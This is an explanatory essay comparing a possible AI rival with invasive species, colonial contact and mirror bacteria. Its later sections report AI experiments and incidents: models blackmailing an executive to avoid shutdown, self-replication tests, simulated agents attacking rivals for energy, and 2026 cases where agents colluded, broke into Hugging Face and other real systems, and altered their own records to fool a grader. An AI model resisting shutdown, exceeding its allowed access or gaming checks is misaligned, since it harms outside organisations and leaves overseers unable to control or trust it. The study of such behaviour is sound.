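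Another difficulty is that the machine may outlive its makers. Garrett describes two kinds of disaster. In one, rival states give AI control of their weapons and a nuclear war destroys people and machines alike, leaving a silent planet. In the other, a superintelligence kills its makers, perhaps because they use energy and space that it could use. That machine would survive, and Garrett accepts that post-biological civilizations would be especially well suited to spreading through the galaxy. If such takeovers were common and the machines went on to collect more energy elsewhere, astronomers should see their waste heat, or the machines should already be here. On Kipping's figures, about one such machine per million galaxies would be enough to fill half the universe.

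Perhaps the machines stay at home. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) discusses Popov's argument that AI would lack the human desire for prestige and so might see no point in expanding. The paper argues in response that what is rational depends on a machine's goals. A machine that wanted to preserve knowledge or protect itself from disaster would have reason to send out at least some small, quiet probes, which might escape notice. Machine successors are therefore compatible with a silent sky only if nearly all of them stay quiet, since a few ambitious ones could fill the galaxy.

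The silence is thus some evidence against the idea that AI often kills its makers and then spreads conspicuously, but it is almost no evidence about whether AI could kill everyone on Earth. An AI that did so and stayed here might produce nothing that telescopes like ours could detect even from the nearest star.

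## What invasions and first contacts on Earth show

Earth has a long record of meetings between different kinds of life, while telescopes have revealed nothing about such meetings elsewhere. People have carried tens of thousands of species to new places, where some of them wiped out native species. Modern humans outlasted the Neanderthals, and European colonists brought catastrophe to peoples who had never encountered them. Writers on aliens and machines draw most of their analogies from cases like these. Ecologists also have a mathematical theory of when one competitor eliminates another.

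### When competition ends in extinction

The Lotka–Volterra equations for competition, which bear the names of the mathematicians Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra, describe two species that use the same resources:

d*N*₁/d*t* = *r*₁*N*₁(1 − (*N*₁ + *αN*₂)/*K*₁)

d*N*₂/d*t* = *r*₂*N*₂(1 − (*N*₂ + *βN*₁)/*K*₂)

Here *N*₁ and *N*₂ are the sizes of the two populations, and *r*₁ and *r*₂ are their growth rates when the populations are small. The carrying capacities *K*₁ and *K*₂ are the population sizes the habitat could support if each species lived there alone. The competition coefficient *α* measures how much one member of the second species slows the first species' growth, compared with one extra member of the first. The coefficient *β* measures the effect of the first species on the second in the same way.

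Suppose both carrying capacities are 100 and both coefficients are 0.5. Each species stops growing when its own number plus half of the other's equals 100, so both settle at about 67. The habitat then holds about 133 animals, more than either species could reach alone, because the two use it somewhat differently.

If *β* rises to 1.5 and nothing else changes, the second species dies out. Once the first species reaches 100, it limits the second's growth as much as 150 of the second's own members would, but the habitat can support only 100 of them. The second species therefore keeps shrinking, no matter how few members are left.

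When the carrying capacities are equal, both species survive if both competition coefficients are below 1, meaning each species limits its own growth more than its rival's. If both coefficients are above 1, the species with a large enough head start wins. Differences in niche (the food, places and conditions a species uses) keep the coefficients low, which prevents one species from eliminating the other.

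If two species have identical needs, both coefficients are 1, and even a tiny advantage decides the outcome. With carrying capacities of 101 and 100, the second species dies out, but very slowly. A small population of it that would grow by 10 per cent a year on its own would instead shrink by about 0.1 per cent a year and take roughly 700 years to halve.

Machines could affect people much more than people affect machines. If machines covered farmland with solar panels, they might leave people without food, while hungry people might barely slow the machines. In the equations, that imbalance would be enough to eliminate people even if the machines weren't hostile. The coefficients in the equations are fixed, but in reality people could change them by finding other food or restricting the machines.

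### Invasive species

Ecologists call a species alien if people have carried it outside its natural range, and invasive if it then spreads and does harm. In its 2023 assessment, IPBES, the intergovernmental body that reviews research on biodiversity, counted more than 37,000 established alien species, of which more than 3,500 are invasive. Only 218, or about 0.6 per cent of the established alien species, are documented to have wiped out at least one local population of a native species. The true share is probably higher because nobody has studied the effects of many alien species.

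Invaders nevertheless cause a large share of extinctions. IPBES reports that they contributed to 60 per cent of recorded global extinctions and were the only known cause of 16 per cent. The 60 per cent figure may be too high. In the chapter behind it, IPBES lists 327 extinct species with invaders among the causes and treats invaders as a significant cause for 186 of them, which is 57 per cent of the 327, not of all extinctions. *Scientists' warning on invasive alien species* lists invaders as a driver for 261 of 782 extinct animal species and 39 of 153 extinct plant species, about a third of the total.

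Most of these losses happened on islands, including 90 per cent of the extinctions that IPBES considers invaders to have played a significant part in causing. Island species often have small populations, nowhere to retreat to and no experience of predators such as cats and rats. *Scientists’ warning*, an article on island biodiversity, estimates that people are 12 times as likely to drive an island species extinct as a continental one.

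Humanity resembles an island species in some ways, since it lives on one planet and has never faced a technologically superior rival. But there are more than 8 billion people, and they live in almost every climate and eat many kinds of food. Those traits usually make a species hard to wipe out.

Competition seems to have caused few of the extinctions. *Global Patterns and Drivers of Avian Extinctions* (Szabo, Khwaja and colleagues, 2012) covers 279 bird species and subspecies that have died out, or probably died out, since 1500. Invaders contributed to 152 of these losses. Of those, 117 involved predation, 31 habitat damage, 29 disease and only 6 competition. Some birds were harmed in more than one way.

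According to IPBES, competition accounts for 24 per cent of the documented ways in which invaders harm native species, compared with 18 per cent for predation. Competitors therefore often harm native species without eliminating them. The extinction record may still understate their effect, because competitors can take centuries to eliminate a species and the loss of a food supply is less obvious than predation.

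The same competitor can also have very different effects in different places. A comb jelly called the sea walnut ate so much of the Black Sea's plankton that it contributed to the collapse of the anchovy population. It also reached the Mediterranean, the Baltic and the North Sea, but no such collapse followed.

Invasive predators can be so destructive because, like berserkers, they often don't depend on any one kind of victim. A rat that eats the last eggs of a rare bird can still live on seeds and insects.

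People deliberately introduced some of the worst invasive species because they expected them to be useful. From the 1950s to the 1970s, they released the rosy predator snail on many Pacific islands to control another introduced snail, the giant African land snail. It also ate native snails, and IPBES cites an estimate that it alone caused at least 134 extinctions. The people who released it chose it because it ate snails, but they couldn't control which snails it ate. Developers who select AI systems for a useful ability could make a similar mistake, though they can test a system far more thoroughly than anyone tested the snail.

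People can sometimes remove invasive species. IPBES reports that 88 per cent of eradication attempts on 998 islands over the past century succeeded, especially those aimed at mammals and other vertebrates. Eradication works best against small, isolated populations that spread slowly. Boudry hopes that people could hunt down feral AI, but the evidence from islands supports this only if they caught it early, since software can cross the world in seconds.

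Humans have done more direct damage than most of the species they carried. Szabo and colleagues found that hunting contributed to 52 per cent of extinctions of full bird species. On continents, the main cause was habitat loss to agriculture. Farmers who cleared forests were rarely hostile to the birds, so this is probably the best-documented example of a more capable species eliminating others through indifference.

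### Neanderthals and gorillas

Neanderthals lived in Europe and western Asia for hundreds of thousands of years. They disappeared about 40,000 years ago, within several thousand years of modern humans spreading through Europe. The two groups hunted many of the same animals and used the same caves, so their niches overlapped far more than the niches of humans and machines would.

Such a replacement doesn't require a war. If modern humans began as 1 per cent of the combined population and grew 2 per cent faster than Neanderthals in each 25-year generation, they would make up half of it after about 5,800 years. In 2016 the biologists William Gilpin, Marcus Feldman and Kenichi Aoki added culture to the Lotka–Volterra equations and found that a small group of modern humans could replace a larger Neanderthal population if its culture gave it a sufficient advantage.

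That result shows only that competition could have been enough to wipe out the Neanderthals. They lived in small, inbred groups that bad luck or a changing climate could also have wiped out, and researchers still disagree about how much each cause mattered. Neanderthals and modern humans also had children together, and most people whose ancestry lies outside Africa get roughly 2 per cent of their DNA from Neanderthals, so part of the Neanderthal lineage survived through interbreeding. Machines and people have no comparable way to merge, unless Rainey and Hochberg's speculation that the two could become a single evolutionary individual proves correct.

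Writers on AI more often use the example of gorillas. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom observed that the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on the gorillas themselves, and suggested that humanity's fate could come to depend on a superintelligent machine. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell used the name "gorilla problem" for the question of whether people could keep control of their future alongside more intelligent machines.

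Both species of gorilla are critically endangered because of hunting, disease and the loss of their forests, though few people want them to disappear. Mountain gorillas, a subspecies, have recovered from a few hundred to more than 1,000 because people protect them. Gorillas are therefore better evidence that a less capable species loses control of its future than that it dies out. Losing control could be an existential catastrophe for humanity even if humans survived.

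Intelligence alone may not explain why gorillas declined. Modern humans existed for well over 100,000 years before they had much effect on gorilla numbers, and their power grew as their population increased and they accumulated tools and knowledge. A very intelligent machine might likewise pose little danger until it could obtain resources, although it would start with access to what people had already learned and built. The comparison also leaves out the advantage people have as the mach ​ines' builders, since gorillas never designed humans, tested them or decided which of them could reproduce.

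### When human societies met

Before Hawking compared aliens with Columbus, the geographer Jared Diamond argued in *The Third Chimpanzee* (1991) that advanced visitors might treat humans as humans have treated chimpanzees and peoples with less powerful technology. He thought humanity would be wise to avoid being noticed.

The best measurements of the effects of contact come from the Amazon, where some first meetings happened recently enough for doctors, missionaries and anthropologists to record them. Walker, Sattenspiel and Hill (2015), in *Mortality from contact-related epidemics among indigenous populations in Greater Amazonia*, compiled records of 117 epidemics that struck 59 Indigenous societies between 1875 and 2008. The epidemics killed more than 11,000 people. Death rates averaged 25 per cent and ranged from less than 1 per cent to 97 per cent. Measles, influenza and malaria caused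 three quarters of the epidemics.

The median epidemic struck a population of 180 and killed 32 of them within a year. These societies were too small to keep diseases such as measles circulating. An outbreak would infect nearly everyone and die out, and by the time the disease returned, most of the immune survivors might be dead. And when everyone fell ill at once, nobody could find food or care for children.

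Epidemics returned to the same society about every seven years on average. If each one killed a quarter of the people and births replaced none of the dead, eight epidemics in about 50 years would leave 10 per cent of the original population. *The Articulation of the Indigenous Peoples of Brazil* reports losses on that scale, some of which happened much faster, and attributes them to disease.

| People | Period | Loss of population |
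|---|---|---|
| Munduruku | 1875–1956 | 93% |
| Kaingang of São Paulo | 1912–1956 | 92.7% |
| Nambikwara | 1948–1956 | 90% |
| Asurini | 1953–1962 | 81.5% |
| Karajá | 1940–1956 | 75% |

These figures don't show what share of deaths after contact disease caused. Walker and colleagues counted only epidemics, so their data leave out people whom settlers shot or starved. An exact share may not be meaningful, because a family that fled its gardens during an attack and then died of measles was a victim of both violence and disease. Historians generally regard disease as the largest killer across the Americas, but the balance varied from place to place.

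On Hispaniola, the Caribbean island where Columbus founded his first settlements, the Spanish counted only about 26,000 of the original inhabitants in 1514. Estimates of their number in 1492 start at around 100,000 and go much higher. The first well-documented smallpox epidemic began in 1518, so smallpox can't explain most of the collapse. Other infections may have arrived earlier, but forced labour, hunger and killing also played a large part. Disease therefore played a smaller part in Hawking's own example than in many others in the Americas.

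The comparison is weaker for disease. European germs had adapted to human bodies over thousands of years, so they could also infect people in America. Alien germs would have evolved in creatures with a different chemistry, so most probably couldn't infect humans, and machines would carry none. In H. G. Wells's *The War of the Worlds*, Earth's germs kill the invaders.

The comparison with conquest depends on motive and distance. Colonists wanted land, gold and labour, and could cross the Atlantic in weeks to take them. Aliens would have little reason to cross interstellar space for metals or human workers. People who build intelligent machines are closer to the position of colonized peoples in this respect, because the machines would share their land and energy supply.

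Contact among humans also shows how much depends on what people do after the first meeting. Kim Hill, who co-wrote the Amazonian study, was present soon after several first contacts. In 1978, missionaries and anthropologists gave antibiotics and food to a group of 25 Ache people in Paraguay, and only one died from contact-related disease. In Peru, missionaries who meant the Yora no harm looked after them for up to six months, but dozens of people died within weeks after the missionaries went on leave.

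Surviving peoples often recovered. Walker and colleagues report that populations began to grow again within a decade of contact, at nearly 4 per cent a year. *Are Isolated Indigenous Populations Headed toward Extinction?* argues that a people reduced to as few as 30 to 50 members can still have reasonable long-term prospects. All five peoples in the table still exist. Other societies vanished, but the record as a whole supports Hawking and Diamond's fear of catastrophe better than it does a prediction of human extinction.

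### An estimate of hostile civilizations

In 2022, news reports claimed that about four hostile civilizations might exist in the Milky Way. They were describing a preprint by Alberto Caballero, a doctoral student in conflict resolution, who tried to estimate the number from the history of human invasions. *Estimating the prevalence of malicious extraterrestrial civilizations* (Caballero, 2022) gives an estimate of 0.22, and the figure of four doesn't appear in it.

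He counted 158 invasions by 51 countries between 1915 and 2022. He multiplied each country's share of the invasions by its share of world military spending, added up the results and divided by the world's 195 countries. This gave 0.026 per cent, which he called the current probability that humans would invade another civilization. He raised it to 0.028 per cent to be cautious.

Caballero then noted that invasions had become 1.15 per cent less frequent each year over the past half century, while energy use had grown. He extended both trends by about 260 years, to when humanity would use 10¹⁶ watts and, he assumed, could reach nearby stars. This lowered the probability to 0.0014 per cent. Multiplying that by 15,785, an upper estimate of the number of civilizations in the galaxy, gives 0.22 hostile civilizations.

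The estimate of four hostile civilizations doesn't account for the decline. Specktor's *4 hostile alien civilizations may lurk in the Milky Way* reports that Caballero told Vice News the total would be 4.42 if it included civilizations that, like ours, can't yet travel between stars. He left this figure out of the preprint partly because such civilizations couldn't reach anyone.

The calculation doesn't measure a probability of invasion in any ordinary sense. About two thirds of the initial figure comes from the United States, because it tops both lists. If American military spending fell and other countries spent more, the supposed hostility of aliens would change too. Dividing by 195 makes the result smaller still, although one aggressive country would be enough to endanger another planet. Countries on Earth launched 158 invasions in about a century, so if containing invaders made a civilization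 hostile, all 15,785 civilizations would be hostile.

Caballero also makes an arithmetic error. He assumes that the galaxy has at least 40 billion potentially habitable planets, so 0.22 hostile civilizations would mean a chance of about 1 in 180 billion that a message reached one of them. He gives about 1 in 1.8 billion, which is 100 times too high. He then compares the chance per message with the chance per year of a huge asteroid impact, but neither number measures how dangerous a reply would be.

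Taylor (2022) objects in *Malicious aliens and why Caballero's estimates about them should be rejected* that the method uses questionable hypotheses and omits important parameters. Caballero acknowledged that he had considered only life as we know it and that nobody knows the minds of extraterrestrials. His estimate therefore deserves almost no weight, either as a warning about aliens or as reassurance.

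### Mirror bacteria

Rivals needn't be intelligent to be dangerous. Biologists worry about mirror bacteria, artificial cells that don't exist yet. Many biological molecules can take left-handed and right-handed forms that mirror each other like a pair of gloves. Life on Earth builds its proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms.

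In December 2024, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues warned against making mirror organisms in *Confronting risks of mirror life*. Some of the 38 authors had spent years working towards the technology. Two of them later wrote in Think Global Health that such organisms could be possible within 10 to 30 years and might resist many immune mechanisms. Immune systems recognise many invaders by the shapes of their molecules, and mirror-image shapes might not trigger the usual response. The viruses and microscopic predators that limit ordinary bacteria might also be ineffective against mirror bacteria.

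The warning came with a 300-page technical report. *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*, by McCarty and Moorhouse, describes the main concern, that mirror bacteria could spread around the world, cause fatal infections in people and drive vulnerable plants and animals to extinction. Doctors might be able to treat some patients, but nobody could treat all the plants and animals in the wild.

An ordinary epidemic often dies out when it runs short of people to infect, as measles did in small Amazonian societies. A bacterium that could also live in soil or water wouldn't face that limit, so it could kill the last member of a species and survive, as a rat can on an island. The chytrid fungus, which people have spread across several continents, is a partial precedent. It has contributed to a severe decline in amphibians and caused the extinction of several species of harlequin toad.

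Most microbes are much less destructive. IPBES attributes 1,215 local extinctions to invasive species, and only 15 of those to microbes. Mirror bacteria might also fail to spread. They would need enough food that their reversed chemistry could use, and they would have to survive alongside natural bacteria that have adapted over billions of years. Nobody has made a complete mirror bacterium, so the case that they would be dangerous rests on inference from biochemistry and immunology.

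If the inference is right, it weakens the claim that alien germs would be harmless because their chemistry was different. An unfamiliar chemistry could make an infection less likely to take hold, but it could also make the infection harder for the body to detect. Mirror bacteria would be made by people, and they would be dangerous without any intent to harm, because they could multiply where little could stop them.

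Some researchers have replied that mirror cells are too far off to justify restrictions now, and that broad limits could hinder useful chemistry. Individual mirror molecules can't reproduce, and they may make good drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. Adamala and colleagues accept that such molecules are valuable but object to creating whole organisms. It is harder to decide where policy should draw the line, because some of the tools for making mirror molecules would also help researchers make a mirror cell.

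Waiting for proof that mirror life is dangerous would be unwise, because the most direct proof would be an organism that might be impossible to recall. In February 2025, participants at a biotechnology meeting at Asilomar, California, recommended that nobody create mirror life unless research showed it would be safe. UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee also recommended a precautionary moratorium on making mirror cells. Neither recommendation is legally binding.

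## What AI systems do in experiments and in use

Nobody has made a mirror bacterium, but self-copying software has existed for decades, and AI agents now run for days at a time with access to real computers. Researchers can therefore observe whether machines do what the argument requires of a rival, which is to copy themselves or otherwise persist, gather resources and resist people who try to stop them. A rival would be more dangerous if it could also work with other machines against people.

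### Programs that copy themselves

Ray wrote the first self-copying program in Tierra by hand. In *Computational Life* (2024), researchers at Google and the University of Chicago studied whether such programs could arise without a designer. They filled a computer with short random programs, none of which could copy itself, then repeatedly joined two programs, ran the result and split it again. Nothing rewarded copying, but self-copying programs tended to appear, even without random mutations, because programs could rewrite themselves and each other.

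Self-replication can therefore begin by accident among very short programs. Modern AI models are far too large to arise that way, so the more relevant question is whether an existing model can reproduce and evolve. Hintze (2026) tested this in *Self-Replicating Language Models* because of the dark forest argument and competitive exclusion. Hintze reasons that AI could become the kind of competitor that these two ideas describe only if it can evolve.

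The easiest way for a model to reproduce is to copy the file that holds its weights. Pan and colleagues showed in 2024 that AI agents could do this, but exact copies don't evolve. Hintze therefore used a method that allows copying errors, which act as mutations. A small model writes out a program, the program builds and trains a new model, and the new model learns to write out the same program.

Over three generations, 43 of 60 offspring programs were exact copies. The other 17 contained fatal errors. When Hintze added text that the computer ignores, one model made a harmless error in it, and all 20 of its offspring inherited the error. These tiny models therefore met Lewontin's conditions. In another version, only the part of the program that played a simple block-catching game could mutate, and a lineage learned to play perfectly.

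Evolution of this kind may stop itself, because a variant that copies itself without mistakes has an advantage but no longer varies. If 43 copies in 60 work, such a variant would leave about 1.4 times as many working offspring as the others, and its numbers relative to theirs would grow about 28-fold in ten generations. Something similar happened when Hintze let models copy and mutate their own weights. At the highest mutation rate most populations died out, but 12 survived by disabling the line of code that caused mutations, after which they copied themselves perfectly and could no longer adapt.

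Larger models are harder to reproduce with variation. Hintze had a model with 600 million weights teach a new one by generating text for it to learn from. After about two days of training on a rented data-centre chip, the new model copied the reproduction program well but had only about a third of its parent's advantage over guessing on standard tests. Hintze estimates that training 100 better copies would take four and a half years on one consumer graphics card. That would deter a hobbyist, but 100 cards could do it in about 16 days, so cost alone wouldn't stop a company.

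Hintze also asked larger models to write a self-copying program. Five of nine leading models succeeded, as did two of seven mid-sized open-weight models, but none of 18 smaller models did. The smallest that succeeded had 27 billion weights, 45 times as many as the model in the teaching experiment. The models that can write such a program are therefore much too big for Hintze's method to reproduce in large numbers.

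No one has yet tested whether a model could copy its weights exactly and then train the copy on new material without human help. This would require few resources and would produce variation, because the copy's descendants would inherit what it learned and change it. People already alter open-weight models in much the same way.

### Copying without permission

To spread beyond its developer's computers, an AI system would have to obtain its own weights, find computing power, start a copy there and keep it running. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built 86 tasks to measure whether models could do this. Its paper *RepliBench* (2025) reported that the five models tested posed no credible threat of self-replication, but that they could do many of the component tasks and were improving quickly.

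UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time on 11 of the benchmark's 20 evaluations. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time, but the institute thought models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions. The models were better at obtaining money and computing power than at installing themselves on new computers and staying there.

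The tasks are also easier than their real-world equivalents. UK AISI used simulated payment processors and cloud companies where possible, and tested each skill separately. A system with a 60 per cent chance of completing each of four stages, and no chance to retry, would have a 13 per cent chance of completing all four. A system that could try many times would do better, although each failure might alert someone.

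The ability to replicate also does not show that a model tends to do so. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* quotes the institute as saying there is "not yet evidence" that models try to replicate spontaneously. That finding and the 60 per cent figure both date from 2025, and the agents involved in the 2026 incidents were more capable.

### Agents that can starve

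Other experiments put language models in artificial worlds with limited resources. Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, adapted Sugarscape, a 1990s simulation in which simple agents gather food on a grid. They replaced those agents with language models. An agent used 2 units of energy to move and 1 to stay still, gained 50 by reaching food, and died when its energy ran out. It could also share energy, use 150 units to reproduce, or kill another agent and take its energy.

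The instructions described the rules but did not tell the agents to survive. When food was plentiful, agents reproduced without being asked. In a longer simulation with up to 60 agents, only two of the models attacked, and one of them, GPT-4o, also shared energy often.

Masumori and Ikegami then placed two agents next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no food anywhere. In some trials they added one sentence telling the agent that it was a player in a simulation game. The table gives the percentage of trials in which agents attacked or shared.

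| Model | Attacked | Attacked when told it was a game | Shared | Shared when told it was a game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83 | 17 | 0 | 17 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 17 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 0 | 17 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0 | 0 | 83 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Five of the eight models never attacked, even though killing the other agent would have roughly doubled the time they had left. The five included GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, which are among the larger models, although Masumori and Ikegami write that larger models are more aggressive.

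The effect of the extra sentence is also uncertain. Every percentage is a multiple of one sixth, which suggests only six trials per condition. If so, GPT-4o attacked in five of six trials without the sentence and one of six with it. Chance would produce a gap that large about 8 per cent of the time if the sentence made no difference. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the paper's text reports the opposite of what its table shows.

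Masumori and Ikegami read the drop in GPT-4o's attacks as a sign of a genuine survival instinct, since it attacked more when the danger seemed real. But a lasting drive should not depend so heavily on one sentence. The models learned from human writing, to which Masumori and Ikegami themselves trace the behaviour. That writing is full of stories about desperate people fighting over food, and an agent could be continuing that kind of story. The source of the behaviour would make no difference to a victim, but it matters for predicting what the same model will do elsewhere.

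In another test, agents were told to fetch treasure from beyond a poisoned area. When the path was safe, seven of the eight models always obeyed. When it was poisoned, four models obeyed in only a third of trials, but GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro still obeyed every time. The refusals don't prove that the models were trying to preserve themselves either. Agents were also told that they would die soon after stepping on the poison, so an agent that cared only about the treasure might have stayed back because it expected to die before reaching it.

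In *The Energy Society* (Hansen, Tonini and Torrielli, 2026), five agents running on fairly small models used energy for every token, or fragment of text, they produced. A thousand tokens used 30 units on the smaller models and 45 on the largest. The agents earned between 200 and 800 units by answering exam questions correctly. An agent that ran out of energy shut down, but another agent could revive it by donating some.

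Here the agents did have instructions to survive, and also to maximize either their own energy or the group's total. Agents with the group goal gave energy to others that had shut down, and some of the givers shut down as a result. In one version Hansen and colleagues added a way to sabotage other agents that used little energy, but the agents rarely chose it. Agents told to maximize their own energy sometimes gave self-serving advice. In the basic competitive version the three smallest models never ran out of energy, so they had little need to harm others.

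Both studies found that behaviour depends on the model and on a few words of instruction. *Same Method, Different Task* (2026) raises a more basic objection to using language models as stand-ins for societies. It argues that cooperation and betrayal matter because each party could gain by acting against the group, whereas language-model agents, which it calls "sophisticated but disinterested", have nothing at stake. On that view, an agent that "dies" in a simulation has lost nothing, so its attacks are better evidence of how a system with no interests might behave when its instructions describe a fight for survival than of how a system with real interests would behave.

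### Blackmail in a fictional company

In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), the AI company Anthropic tested whether models would act against people to avoid replacement. It placed 16 models from several developers in fictional companies and gave them control of an email account. In the best-known scenario, a model learned from emails that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that afternoon.

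Many of the models threatened to reveal the executive's affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 96 per cent of trials, and GPT-4.1 in 80 per cent. In a more extreme scenario, the executive was trapped in a room with too little oxygen, and most of the models were willing to cancel the emergency alert that would have saved him. Some models also acted harmfully when nobody threatened to replace them but the company's plans conflicted with their assigned goal. Instructions not to harm people reduced this behaviour but did not eliminate it.

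Anthropic acknowledged that the scenarios were contrived. The researchers had removed most of the harmless options and placed the compromising information where a model would notice it. They knew of no case in which a model had behaved this way in real use. A rate of 96 per cent therefore measures how often a model took the harmful option in a scenario built to lead there, and gives almost no information about how often models meet such a situation.

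Models may also recognise that a scenario is fictional. The researchers had Claude Opus 4 consider whether the situation was real or a test. It blackmailed the executive in 55 per cent of the trials in which it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those in which it concluded that it was being tested. The model may behave better when it suspects it is being watched, but the two groups of trials may also have differed in other ways, since the researchers did not control what the model concluded.

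*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by researchers at AISI and elsewhere, compares research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. The ape researchers relied on striking anecdotes and saw human abilities in behaviour that had simpler explanations. The paper calls for clear hypotheses and proper control conditions. Anthropic's study did include controls, in which models had neither a conflicting goal nor a threat of replacement and did not resort to blackmail. The comparison is still a fair warning against inferring a motive from a threatening email.

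### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents attacked a real company without being told to. OpenAI had set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a test of whether AI systems can exploit a specified software flaw. Each agent was supposed to work alone. According to the test's designers, 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks were impossible.

OpenAI later invited three outside researchers to investigate. Two came from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, a safety group. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to leave each other messages and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. It also reports that about 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents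 ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, according to Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue*.

The agents had already worked out how to produce correct answers without solving their tasks. But they believed an automated grader would read the record of their work and reject answers obtained that way, and they hoped to learn more about the grader from Hugging Face's data. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI wasn't using such a grader, so the agents could have received full marks by submitting the answers they already had.

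Wijk and colleagues used AI to classify the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. It classified 97 as interested in the grader, 89 in finding solutions or other agents' work, and 66 in shared computers or passwords. It classified understanding the grader as the main motive of about 60. The investigators didn't have time to check these classifications carefully.

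More than 90 per cent of the agents using the message board during the attack took part in it. Many recognised that it was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. One agent declined to join because the activity was malicious. Another vetoed a plan to email a real researcher to ask for access to data, because it regarded the email as unwanted contact or social engineering (manipulating people to get into a system). Only three to six agents considered telling a human what was happening, and none did. Several tried to alter the records of their own actions. In the cases that Wijk and colleagues examined, the agents did this to mislead the grader, and the team found only rare and weak signs of agents trying to hide from people.

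The agents were less self-interested than one would expect from the argument about natural selection. Some ran experiments to get results that would help the others, even though this was likely to ruin their own chance of passing. One agent with a large remaining budget agreed to end its run early after others pressed it to. Another gave its notes to a new agent that had the same task and more time.

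Training is a simpler explanation for the agents' behaviour than kin selection, the evolutionary account of sacrifice among relatives. An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that agents had learned to collaborate in certain cases. Under Hamilton's rule, selection favours helping when *rb* > *c*, where *c* is the cost to the helper, *b* is the benefit to the recipient and *r* is how closely related they are. The value of *r* is one half for full siblings and 1 for exact copies, so selection among copies favours any sacrifice whose benefit to the others exceeds its cost. About 95 per cent of the agents were copies of one internal OpenAI model, but nobody had bred that model through generations of copies helping each other.

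Whatever caused the cooperation, a group of machines that readily sacrifice themselves for each other could be harder to stop than a group in which each tries to save itself. Within days, these agents also built systems for assigning work, resolving conflicts and checking who had sent a message.

The investigation had serious limits. The three researchers had six days on site and could not run the main model themselves. They had far too much text to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had also taken part in the attack, to analyse it. They found that it made errors and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was analysing, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them. An agent's written reasoning may also leave out some of what caused its behaviour.

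### Other incidents in 2026

The Hugging Face attack wasn't isolated. By late September OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations possibly affected by its models, Tom's Guide reports. Big Technology's *Here’s Everything OpenAI’s Bots (And Others) Have Hacked Or Considered Hacking* lists probes of several US government websites and says Australia's prime minister accused OpenAI's agents of breaking into the country's health insurance system. OpenAI told ITPro that nothing else it had found was as severe or as large as the Hugging Face attack (*OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*).

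Google, Meta and Anthropic also acknowledged that their models had entered real systems without permission. They blamed tests that people had accidentally left connected to the internet. ITPro reports that Anthropic found its first three cases by scanning 141,000 records of test runs, or one in 47,000. The rate among agents that had the chance must be higher, since agents without an internet connection can't break into outside systems. Anthropic's scan missed a fourth case, in which a model had accidentally made its own task impossible.

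In August, AISI reported on 122 test runs of seven models, in which it had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off some safeguards. *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that AISI found 19 actions outside the agents' instructions. The worst was an attempt to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. Because AISI chose permissive conditions, these numbers can't be used to estimate how often such actions occur in ordinary use.

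In an October experiment, the research company Trajectory Labs told about 40 agents to obtain the official answers to mathematics problems that didn't exist, and repeatedly told them never to give up. According to AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, a second-hand account in Russian, the agents probed the live website of Epoch AI, which runs the mathematics test. Some returned to it after the researchers had moved the experiment to a local copy. Trajectory Labs identified the model as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI could not confirm this.

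On 18 November, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts that would have secretly copied outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, though it never ran them. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that OpenAI suspected this was a side effect of training models to resist prompt injections, which are instructions that outsiders hide in text an agent reads, but said it was uncertain. If OpenAI is right, safety training itself can produce behaviour that looks hostile.

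### Rivalry or the pursuit of a task?

The computer scientist Stuart Russell described the July events as a "significant loss of control" and warned that the same could happen in financial markets. OpenAI called the agents' actions "a byproduct of the models attempting to solve the cybersecurity evaluations". Both descriptions can be true, because people can lose control of a system that is only trying to pass a test. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, thinks the problem is probably "as simple as engineering".

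Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, gave her own view on the blog Planned Obsolescence, where she called the attack a major warning shot, and possibly the last one. A reader replied that the explanation might be simpler than a hidden motive, since communicating, hiding information or influencing whoever judges the result may help a system that is trying very hard to complete a task.

Most of the evidence from July favours the reader's explanation. The agents' goal came from their assignment, and many of them looked for ways to cheat because their tasks were impossible. One agent, which had directed much of the earlier work on cheating, seemed to lose interest in Hugging Face when other agents found no link between the company's systems and the programs used in the test. The agents concentrated on deceiving a piece of software and paid little attention to the people who could have switched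 them off, whereas a rival would be expected to focus on those people.

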